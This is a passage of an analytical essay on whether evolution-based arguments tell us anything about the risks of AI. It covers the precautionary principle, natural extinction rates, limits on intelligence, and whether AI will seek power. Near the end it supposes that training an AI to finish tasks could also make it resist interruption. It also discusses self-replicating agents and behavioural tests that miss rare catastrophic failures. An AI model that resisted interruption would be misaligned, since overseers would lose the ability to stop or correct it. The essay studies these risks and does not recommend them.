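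They also distinguish between two kinds of variation. One unusually heavy person hardly affects the total weight of a crowd, but one billionaire can own more than everyone else in the crowd combined. Statisticians call the distribution of weight thin-tailed and that of wealth fat-tailed. Harm has a thin tail when mishaps are small and independent, and a fat tail when one failure can trigger others everywhere.

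According to Taleb and colleagues, changes in nature mostly carry thin-tailed risks. A mutation starts in one organism, and a harmful one usually dies out locally. Oceans, mountains and deserts keep much of the remaining damage from spreading. Life has survived trillions of such trials over some three billion years. Traditional plant breeding works similarly, because farmers try new varieties locally and abandon the bad ones. An engineer who moves a fish gene into a tomato skips most of this process, and a seed company can then sell the result across a continent within a few years.

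They reply to Sunstein that their argument does not require nature to be kind or perfect. They respect nature for its track record and "its sheer statistical power as a risk evaluator". They use that record to argue about what will survive, so they do not commit the naturalistic fallacy.

Their argument also depends heavily on how good the record is. They say that the harm from ruin is effectively infinite, so any probability of ruin above zero outweighs every finite benefit. But a ban on modified crops might also have some tiny probability of ending in ruin, for instance if a crop disease arrived that only genetic engineering could stop. If both options have infinite expected harm, comparing them gives no reason to prefer either, and we are back to the paralysis Sunstein described. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating the risk of ruin from ordinary natural variation as practically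 zero, on the grounds that life has survived so much of it.

### Replies about crops

Most of the published replies concern biology. Steven Novella, writing for The NESS (2014), a sceptics' website, accepted that the mathematics was rigorous but called the argument too absolute and biologically naive. He saw no scientific reason to think transferred genes are inherently risky. Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, summarised the feared sequence: a modified gene makes crops so attractive that the whole world plants them, a new disease then destroys them, and humanity starves. The lab objected that this ignores biological constraints.

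Stuart Hayashi, in an argument that the pro-biotechnology Genetic Literacy Project endorsed, pointed out that Taleb and colleagues never measure the extra risk of genetic engineering over other ways of changing crops. He compared this to running an experiment without a control group. His objection seems right, since traditional crops can also fail over wide areas, as potatoes did in nineteenth-century Ireland. Taleb and colleagues themselves use that famine to illustrate the danger of planting one variety everywhere. David Ropeik, a writer on risk, noted in a piece the site reposted that none of the studies they cite points to ruin rather than more limited harm.

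Taleb responds to biologists by invoking what he calls the carpenter fallacy. He argues that to find out a gambler's chances at roulette, you ask an expert in probability, not the carpenter who built the wheel. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) said he liked that reply and was generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective. But while an expert in probability can work out what happens if one slot in a thousand is ruinous, someone has to examine the wheel to find out whether it has such a slot. For crops, biologists are best placed to do that.

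### How clean is nature's record?

Taleb and colleagues admit that mass extinctions have happened, though at very long intervals. They attribute most of nature's safety to barriers that stop harm from spreading. The extinctions, they argue, came from rare events, such as meteorite impacts and huge volcanic eruptions, that spread damage through the air and oceans. Fossils show five major mass extinctions in the past 541 million years. Counting smaller ones, there were 18, or about one every 30 million years.

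Life has survived natural variation for three billion years, but more than 99 per cent of all the species that have ever existed are extinct. This record is therefore evidence that life as a whole can withstand such variation, but much weaker evidence that any particular species, including humans, can.

Anyone who looks back will find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was. This limits what can be inferred from Taleb and colleagues' argument that if nature's variations had been more extreme, "we would not be here today", even though the claim is true. If a thousand planets had life, and each had only a 1 per cent chance of keeping it for three billion years, life would survive on about ten of them. Any scientists on those ten would find an unbroken record of life, but they would be wrong to take it as proof that their planets had been safe.

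### What 200,000 years of survival can show

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) tried to measure natural risk in a way that deals with this problem. They started from the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years and calculated which levels of risk would make that survival very unlikely. This reverses the ruin calculation of Taleb and colleagues, which starts with a risk and gives the chance of survival.

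They assume a constant rate of extinction, *μ*, from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has discovered. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then

P(survive *t* years) = e^(−*μt*)

If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would last 200,000 years only about once in a million attempts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore rule out anything higher with near certainty. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, a species would last that long about one time in ten, so they treat that figure as a more modest bound. The bounds are tighter for longer records:

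| Record | Bound with near certainty | Bound with modest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years, using an older fossil | 1 in 23,000 a year | 1 in 137,000 a year |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 140,000 a year | 1 in 870,000 a year |

These are upper limits, and the true risk of natural extinction may be much lower. Even the highest limit is only about 0.7 per cent per century.

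To account for survivorship bias, they modelled how long a species might take to become capable of studying its own past. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 a year and this step normally took a million years, nearly all such species would die out first. The few that succeeded would have happened to develop very quickly, and they would typically look back on only about 1,000 years. Our record of survival is 200 times as long, so it is still evidence against a risk that high. In the simplest version of the model, the correction changed the bounds by less than a factor of two.

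The correction fails if science can't appear before some fixed time. If every species needed exactly 200,000 years to develop it, anyone asking the question would have a record at least that long, and those first 200,000 years would be no evidence about risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because cultural change has been so uneven. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. They also checked the bounds against other mammals, earlier human species and the frequency of asteroid impacts and other disasters, and found them consistent. The three-billion-year record of life would be harder to defend in this way, since nobody knows how quickly intelligent observers could appear on a planet.

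The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Natural diseases are a mixed case because air travel can now spread them, and the bounds don't cover nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. If 0.1 per cent of nuclear wars ended in human extinction, the lower odds would imply a risk of 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times the loosest natural bound.

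Humanity's survival record is no evidence about a technology that did not yet exist, because our ancestors would have survived the Stone Age just as well whether advanced AI was going to be harmless or deadly. A new technology's own record is usually too short to help. Ten years without an extinction rule out only risks above about 21 per cent a year, by the same modest standard that gave 1 in 87,000. Even that assumes the technology stays the same, and AI has changed enormously in the past ten years.

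Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human activity probably poses a greater risk of extinction than nature does, though they say the human side of the comparison is much more speculative. Their work supports Taleb's view that the natural background risk is low. It can't show that any particular new technology exceeds that risk, because the lack of a track record isn't evidence that a technology is dangerous.

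### Precaution about evolvable AI

Early in 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that this danger was much further away than they thought. Their *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) opens by applying the precautionary principle to AI.

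Müller and colleagues quote the weak Rio version, replacing "environmental degradation" with "the potential damage" so that it covers AI. They then go well beyond it, arguing that if the possibilities include the collapse of human society, people have to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. At Rio, governments agreed only that uncertainty doesn't excuse delaying cost-effective measures. Planning for the worst credible outcome is maximin, so Müller and colleagues need the kind of defence that Gardiner and Sunstein give. The Wingspread participants would put the burden of proof on AI developers, but Müller and colleagues do not.

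One reason they give is that, as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. The ruin arithmetic supports this. A system that fails disastrously once in a million uses would pass 10,000 independent tests without a failure about 99 per cent of the time. Over a billion uses, it would fail about 1,000 times on average. Better methods of looking inside the system might find the fault, but passing the behavioural tests would be weak evidence that it was absent.

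Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), objects that the precautionary principle is biased towards the status quo and may be incoherent, which is close to Sunstein's charge. He gives three cases in which he thinks precaution did more harm than good:

- On nuclear power, he has a good case. Burning coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting accidents. He puts the cost of unnecessary caution at tens of thousands of early deaths, but any such total depends on guessing how many reactors countries would otherwise have built and what they would have replaced.
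- On Golden Rice, a variety that engineers modified to supply vitamin A, he blames a ban for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. This figure is harder to support. There was no single worldwide ban, and breeders also had trouble getting good yields, so opposition can't explain the whole delay.
- On AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine, he says that Denmark and the United Kingdom suspended it over rare blood clots, although COVID itself caused many more clots. Denmark did suspend it. Britain went on using it and offered younger adults alternatives. Denmark also had other vaccines and relatively few infections at the time, which made its decision less costly than it would have been elsewhere.

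Boudry's cases are good evidence against applying a strong precautionary principle to every new technology, but weaker evidence against a principle that covers only ruin. Taleb and colleagues had already excluded vaccines and small-scale nuclear power from theirs, and Müller and colleagues invoke the worst case because it includes the collapse of society. Golden Rice is the difficult case for Taleb, because he does apply his principle to it.

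The cases do show that people can be bad at choosing which catastrophes to worry about. Gardiner used modified crops as an example of where maximin applies, and the philosopher Jon Elster used nuclear power. Sunstein said in 2024 that both examples now look badly out of date. A few false alarms are a reason to ask for more than a frightening possibility, though they don't prove that the next warning is wrong.

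Boudry grants that Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle is reasonable, and that if the experts who predict disaster are right, even permanent bliss would not be worth the gamble. He also supports a proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. But he doubts that the predicted disaster is realistic. In his view, the experts who fear it know a lot about machine learning but too little about what psychologists and biologists have learned about goals. Müller and colleagues, by contrast, cite their agreement with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Limiting the worst case to the range of expert opinion doesn't settle the matter, because that range already runs from harmless to extinction, and under maximin the decision depends on the most pessimistic expert's prediction.

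Sunstein's question about what people would lose makes it easier to choose between policies. People would lose little from a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, since few useful applications need them, so even a small chance of catastrophe could justify the ban. But Sunstein expects that eliminating every worst case from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Someone who wants to ban all advanced AI therefore needs stronger evidence that the danger is real, or an argument that most of the gains would still be available later.

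Taleb's 2014 paper does not discuss AI, but its question about how far harm can spread is also useful there, and the answer does not depend on whether AI is natural. A program that reads scans in one hospital can do serious harm, but the harm stays fairly local and doctors can switch the program off. An agent that copies itself from computer to computer could spread a failure much as an invasive species spreads. If a company runs the same model in millions of places, one hidden fault could appear everywhere at once.

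Neither side of the 2026 exchange bases its main argument on nature being safe. Müller and colleagues treat evolution as a source of danger and compare evolvable AI to the COVID virus. Boudry, the critic of precaution, gives the most reassuring picture of nature. He observes that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, that viruses often become less lethal, and that arms races between species rarely end in permanent victory for one side. He thinks these precedents should be taken seriously, but he still wants obedient AIs to hunt down any that escape. Taleb and colleagues also say that natural selection tends to restrain deadly diseases, because a germ that kills its host too quickly has less chance to spread. But they add that this happens in the species a germ evolved with, and they worry most about diseases that have just jumped to a new host, as HIV did when it reached humans.

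## The argument that evolution would already have produced a greater intelligence

While Taleb and his colleagues trust nature's record as a guide to what will survive, others trust it as a guide to what works well. This second group reasons that natural selection has been shaping nervous systems for more than half a billion years, so a mind much better than the human one would probably exist by now if it were possible. On this view, engineers are unlikely to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The most careful version of this argument comes from a debate about altering human beings.

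### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008) discusses drugs, genetic changes and other ways of making healthy people cleverer, stronger or happier. It proposes that anyone with such an idea should first answer the evolutionary optimality challenge: if this change is an improvement, why have we not already evolved it? Bostrom and Sandberg published an updated version with Matthew van der Merwe in 2023.

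The question of why evolution has not already made a change creates a presumption against making it. The human body is far more complicated than anything engineers have designed, and doctors often do harm even when they are only trying to repair it. Bostrom and Sandberg cite estimates that medical treatment causes 2 to 4 per cent of deaths in the United States. If a small change would make the body work better and could easily have evolved, its absence suggests a hidden drawback. For example, mice that researchers engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain.

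Bostrom and Sandberg compare the presumption to a warning flag. The flag comes down when someone finds a good reason why the change would not have evolved even though people would benefit from it. They describe three kinds of reason, which they call changed tradeoffs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions.

Evolutionary tradeoffs change when people live in different conditions from their ancestors. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns about 60 per cent. Food was often scarce for early humans, and a baby with a larger head was less likely to get through the birth canal, so a bigger or hungrier brain could easily have caused more deaths than it prevented. Many people now have more food than they need, and surgeons can perform caesarean sections. A treatment that made the brain grow slightly more before birth might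 therefore be an improvement today. The same reasoning doesn't justify every way of enhancing the brain. Stimulants such as modafinil let people sleep less, and if sleep served only to save energy, people could make up for the loss by eating more. But sleep has other functions that scientists don't fully understand, so there is still reason for caution about reducing it.

Value discordance is a mismatch between what natural selection favours and what people want. Suppose a drug makes people more compassionate. The body could probably have evolved to make a similar substance, so more compassion must have put those who felt it at some disadvantage. A compassionate hunter-gatherer might have spared an enemy who later came back to kill him, or helped people who never returned the favour. These habits would have reduced his number of descendants, but many people would like their neighbours to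 behave this way more often, so a society might gladly accept the disadvantage that kept the trait from evolving.

Evolutionary restrictions are limits on what natural selection can reach. Before modern surgery, appendicitis was life-threatening and especially likely to strike the young, so people would probably have been better off without an appendix. But a small appendix is more prone to the disease than a large one. Selection works mostly through small changes, and each small step towards losing the organ would have raised the risk of appendicitis, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once. Other improvements would have required materials that living cells can't make, such as diamond for tooth enamel.

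Answering the challenge removes one reason to doubt a proposed change, but it doesn't show that the change will work or be safe, so Bostrom and Sandberg still want clinical trials.

### Hoel's free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel applies similar reasoning to AI. He thinks that people who fear superintelligence picture intelligence as a single scale that runs from mice through Einstein to something godlike. He thinks instead that minds suit particular problems as species suit particular habitats, and that whatever makes a mind better at some problems makes it worse at others. He asks his readers to imagine an organism that tolerates heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiplies faster than any germ and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Such a creature is easy to describe but could not exist. Hoel believes that superintelligence is impossible for the same reason, because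 it would have to be better at some problems without being worse at others.

He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. One of them concerns programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new ones. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Wolpert proved that when there are two possible labels, every such program gets exactly 50 per cent of unseen cases right, averaged over every possible problem.

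Suppose, for example, that a program has data showing that the sun rose on each of the past ten days, and it has to predict the eleventh. Two possible histories fit this data, and the sun rises again in only one of them. Wolpert's average counts all possible histories equally, so predicting sunrise scores the same as predicting darkness. Histories can be paired this way for any pattern over any number of days, so no method of prediction beats tossing a coin on this average.

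The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on counting all histories equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption, which describes a world without regularities, past examples are no evidence about new cases. One way to measure regularity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can print "sunrise" a million times, but a program that reproduces a million coin tosses normally has to contain about a million bits. If all strings of a given length are equally likely, at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Nearly all the problems in Wolpert's average therefore resemble lists of coin tosses.

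Real problems have structure that random ones lack. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of many real datasets to well below the size that random labels would need. They also took tables of data on topics such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to predict the labels, which suggests that very different problems have some structure in common.

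If the theorems ruled out machines being better than people at most useful tasks, they would also rule out people being better than lizards at most of them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly argues that if the theorems applied to the real world, general intelligence would be "essentially futile", which contradicts experience.

Hoel knows that the theorems cover all possible problems, however unlikely, and says he relies on a broader principle that improvements always make something else worse. This is often true of a design already close to its limits. A cyclist in perfect condition can't add muscle for sprinting without carrying more weight uphill, but someone who never exercises can get better at both. So the principle caps machine intelligence near the human level only if human minds are already close to the limit, and Hoel's analogy with organisms doesn't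 show that they are.

Tools also weaken the analogy. Humans tolerate cold less well than penguins do, but they can live in the Arctic by wearing coats. Similarly, an AI can call another program to factor large numbers instead of using the same network that writes its stories. An AI also wouldn't need to be the best at everything to be dangerous. Being much better than people at research, persuasion and breaking into computers might be enough.

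When Hoel first made the argument, in 2017, he expected specialised programs to keep beating general ones, and he cited a study in which no game-playing program did well across a range of games. Since then, as Goldblum and colleagues describe, general-purpose networks have replaced many systems built for a single kind of task. Hoel has acknowledged this change and now expects AI with roughly human generality in his lifetime, though he still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

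### Is the brain close to its physical limits?

Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* argues from physics that evolution left little room for improvement, because the brain is about as good as any conventional computer could be on so little power. If this is right, engineers who matched the brain's efficiency would already have made most of the possible gains in hardware, and an AI could not quickly make itself vastly more capable on the chips it already had.

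The calculation starts with the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature the limit is about 0.02 electronvolts, a tiny amount of energy. Cannell argues that practical machines need far more, because random heat would make such a weak signal unreliable. He estimates that a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt. He also treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses that much energy to pass a bit along.

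On these assumptions, the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, need about the same amount. Cannell estimates that the brain runs on roughly 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the minimum.

The brain is also slow. Nerve cells fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Both figures are about a million times lower than for computer chips. Cannell thinks this slowness saves energy. He estimates that a brain running a thousand times faster would use 10 kilowatts, and that one running a million times faster would use 10 megawatts, enough to make an object the size of a brain hotter than the surface of the sun.

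One of his cooling figures seems to be wrong. He calculates that a brain with a radius of 10 centimetres gives off 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as full sunlight delivers. But a sphere of that radius has a surface of about 0.13 square metres, so the answer should be about 80 watts per square metre. Heat therefore limits brain size less than he suggests.

Critics found larger problems. A writer using the name DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that Cannell had confused the laws of physics with the limits of present engineering. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but none for moving one. A hard drive coasting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had also assumed that multiplication in a brain-like machine has to use analogue signals, which takes about 6,000 electronvolts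 per multiplication. The physical minimum for a digital multiplication of the same precision is less than 0.32 electronvolts.

Cannell helped fund a contest that rewarded people for testing his claims, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the result. Four critics won $150 each. One of them, spxtr, calculated that an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, while Cannell had given about 10 as the theoretical minimum. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiny segments, arguing that the voltage in a short wire rises almost everywhere at once, so there is no series of separate bits to copy. The organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" but still found many of Cannell's points about design tradeoffs sensible.

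In the discussion below DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell said that he had always meant conventional computers and agreed that he should say so more carefully. The narrower claim could still be true, and it would matter for how far an AI could improve on fixed hardware. But it concerns the energy each operation uses. Cannell explicitly leaves out how good the brain's learned methods are, and he grants that brains are probably very inefficient at tasks that became important recently, such as multiplying large numbers.

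A limit on efficiency also doesn't stop anyone from using more energy. Cannell himself estimated that once researchers learned what they still didn't know about the brain, they could run brain-sized agents on about a kilowatt each, and that the world could support billions of them, which would not reassure anyone worried about losing control of AI.

### The challenge applied to machines

Bostrom and Sandberg designed their challenge for changes to human beings, so applying it to machine intelligence extends it. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* sets a precedent by applying it to ways of thinking. For example, a band of 50 hunter-gatherers could not have run a medical trial with 1,000 subjects, so it is unsurprising that people have no instinct for statistics.

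Part of the presumption does not apply to machines, because building a computer does not risk breaking a working brain, as a doctor might by altering one. But it is still unclear why a much greater intelligence did not evolve, if one could exist.

The physical differences are enormous. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, can draw 946 megawatts. The other figures for power and speed below are Cannell's.

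| | Human brain | Large AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 10 watts | 946 megawatts |
| Fastest signals | Up to 100 metres a second | About 150,000 kilometres a second |
| Fastest switching | About 1,000 times a second | About a billion times a second |
| Size | About a litre | Buildings covering tens of thousands of square metres |

The tradeoffs that limited the evolution of intelligence are very different for AI. The Colossus 2 data centre can use as much power as about 95 million human brains. No animal could have found enough food for that, but a company can buy the electricity. A data centre also doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, and its parts don't take years to mature. Signals cross it quickly enough that its size isn't a handicap. In the thousandth of a second that the fastest nerve signal needs to travel 10 centimetres, a signal in a wire can travel 150 kilometres.

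Developers clearly want some abilities that natural selection did not favour. Bostrom and Sandberg report that hunter-gatherers apparently needed to count only to five or ten, and that in many modern societies people with higher IQs have fewer children. Being able to prove deep theorems would probably not have helped an ancestor leave more descendants, but developers can train a model directly on mathematics or computer code. The evolutionary argument has more force for skills that early humans used every day, such as moving through a forest or reading a face. Selection worked on those skills for a very long time, so it would be less surprising if they were hard to improve on.

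Bostrom and Sandberg use silicon chips as an example of something that could not have evolved. They add that the lack of a particular tool isn't enough to put a result beyond evolution's reach, because evolution might have produced the same result by other means. The signal speed of a metal wire does seem beyond its reach, since no known nerve comes anywhere near it. Exact copying of learned skills seems to be as well, since an engineer can duplicate a trained network exactly, while every child has to learn to read from the beginning.

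Natural selection may also have had too little time to produce a greater intelligence. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. *Homo sapiens* may not be much older than that. Nothing suggests that the human brain stopped improving because it had reached a limit.

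The absence of anything cleverer than humans is weak evidence of a ceiling for another reason. The first species on a planet that can ask why nothing cleverer has evolved will usually be the cleverest so far. This is true whether it has reached the highest possible intelligence or has only just become clever enough to ask, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Machine intelligence passes the test on all three questions, although one good answer would have been enough. The answers overlap, since cheap electricity could count as a new condition or a new tool. Commenters on *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* noticed a similar overlap in the original categories. One commenter, who had devoted half a thesis to the method, objected more seriously that it looks at a trait's history and neglects how the trait works. That objection applies here too. The test gives no reason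 to expect a ceiling at the human level, but it can't show that a particular AI design will work or that the result would be safe.

### Evolution as proof that intelligence can be built

Others have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same history. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that brains show that intelligence is achievable, just as birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, engineers can probably produce human-level AI before long.

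A single example of a thinking brain is enough to show that the laws of physics allow matter to think. But "before long" also requires that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and that in either case everyone who asks the question will find that it evolved on their own planet. Humanity's origin is therefore subject to the same survivorship problem as its record of avoiding extinction.

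Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. A room number that low is certain after heads but has only a 1 per cent chance after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by a factor of 100, which cancels out the evidence from your room number and makes heads and tails equally likely.

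The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers would then exist. It does so almost regardless of what biologists find, which some people regard as a good reason to reject the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, we have to look for evidence that our existence does not guarantee.

Clever animals outside the human line are evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Both lines later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent along separate lines. Humans would be here to ask how hard intelligence is to evolve even if octopuses were stupid, so the cleverness of octopuses suggests that evolving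 this much intelligence from a very simple nervous system was not exceptionally hard.

The likelihood of other steps toward human intelligence remains uncertain. The wormlike ancestor shared by humans and octopuses already had nerve cells, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, and that step may have taken enormous luck. Octopus brains may also work in a way that could never develop into anything like human intelligence. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented this by driving their closest competitors to extinction.

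The timing of evolution is a further clue. The physicist Brandon Carter suggested that intelligence depends on a series of "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be spread across the whole habitable period. The chance that the last one comes by a given date is then

P(finished by now, if it finishes at all) = (time elapsed ÷ total habitable time)ⁿ

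where *n* is the number of hard steps. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the planet may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, only about 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished this early. With twenty, it would be about 1 per cent. This makes a long series of miracles unlikely, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. But even one or two hard steps could make intelligence extremely rare, because the formula puts no limit on how improbable each step is.

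Some scientists doubt that the evolution of intelligent life involved any hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills et al., 2024) offers an alternative model without them. Its lead author, Dan Mills, told Reuters that the transitions leading to humans "may not have been hard or unlikely in the available time" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine). If the model is right, Chalmers's argument becomes stronger, but so far Mills and his colleagues have shown only that it is a serious possibility.

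Shulman and Bostrom also asked whether engineers could repeat evolution on a computer. They estimated that about 10²⁵ nerve cells are alive at any one time, many of them in insects. To simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest computer in 2012 performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip much of the work, since a great deal of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

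Developers have since made rapid progress by training networks, adjusting them a little after each error, without re-running evolution. The discouraging estimate was therefore for a method that turned out to be unnecessary. Evolution is still proof that general intelligence is physically possible, and moderate evidence that finding it does not take incredible luck. But just as a pigeon proves that flight is possible without indicating how fast a jet can fly, evolution is little guide to how far machines could surpass human intelligence.

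### The ceiling and the AI results of late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

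Many of the best mathematicians had worked on the problem over 167 years without solving it, so it's very hard to maintain that unaided human brains set the upper limit for mathematical reasoning. Anthropic had reported an even clearer case in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). With no human input, an internal Claude model found the central idea for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. This case avoids the objection that a mathematician steered the earlier work, so that the achievement belongs to a person and a machine together.

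Both results are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so they don't show that AI has overtaken people at everything. Hoel could still be right that minds suit particular problems. But to support his claim that gains in one area require losses in another, he would need evidence that AI systems became worse at something else as they became better at mathematics, and neither result provides any.

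Machines have now proved theorems that people could not, but this doesn't settle whether they are as efficient as brains, because a proof doesn't show how much electricity was used to find it. A human brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, and it may still do far more with each watt than any data centre can. Cannell's narrower claim about conventional computers could therefore still be true.

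The speed of further progress is also uncertain, because a system that can prove a hard theorem may not be much help in building a better system. If Cannell is right about conventional chips, further gains will have to come mainly from better software, which can improve overnight, or from more chips and more power, which would take longer because new power stations take years to build.

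## The argument that AI did not evolve and so will not seek power

If machines can become much more capable than people, how they use their abilities matters a great deal. Many people argue that AI won't seek power because, unlike animals, it has no ancestors that had to compete.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun gave the best-known statement of this argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). It runs roughly as follows:

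1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals of surviving and reproducing, and built them in as instincts.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. Therefore AI will serve whatever goals people set for it, and is unlikely to try to dominate us.

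Zador and LeCun think people associate intelligence with a wish to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank. But female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't always bring a wish to dominate. It isn't evidence that intelligence can exist without a wish to survive, because female elephants have that wish too.

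The investor Marc Andreessen put the argument more bluntly in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger quotes at length. Andreessen wrote that billions of years of evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, while AI is math and code that people build, own and control. He concluded that AI has no goals "because it's not alive".

Zador and LeCun accept that an AI can pursue goals people give it, and on this point they are more convincing than Andreessen. A chess program isn't alive, but it reliably finds moves that lead to checkmate, whether or not it really wants to win. Andreessen also can't use human control of AI as a premise, since his critics doubt that control will last.

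### Does only evolution produce a survival drive?

Zador and LeCun give good reasons to think that evolution produces a survival drive, but their conclusion requires that nothing else does. Showing that evolution is one cause doesn't rule out others, just as a lawn can be wet from a sprinkler when it hasn't rained.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, tries to fill this gap. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, compares what selection acts on in biology and in machine learning:

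| | Biological evolution | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What selection acts on | Whole organisms | A network's adjustable numbers, its design, its training method and its data |
| What counts as success | Surviving and reproducing | Doing well on tasks that developers choose |
| What failures contribute | Nothing, because they drop out | Information about how to do better |
| How improvements spread | By descent, so bats can't borrow the wings of birds | Any team can copy a published idea |

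An animal that dies before reproducing can't pass on its genes, so evolution favors self-preservation above all else. Machine learning doesn't reward a particular system for continuing to exist. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency," in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task and otherwise does nothing. He compares this to how people bred dogs and cattle to be useful.

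Drexler allows that AI could develop a survival drive from the training data, from some kinds of training or from commercial pressure. But he thinks such a drive would depend on particular choices, which developers could change. He worries more about systems that become very good at giving people what they seem to want while weakening their judgement.

His account is an improvement because it describes what shapes AI as well as what doesn't. But selecting for one trait can also produce another. If staying switched on helps a system finish its tasks, training it to finish tasks might also make it resist interruption, even though nobody rewarded survival itself.

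### Instrumental convergence

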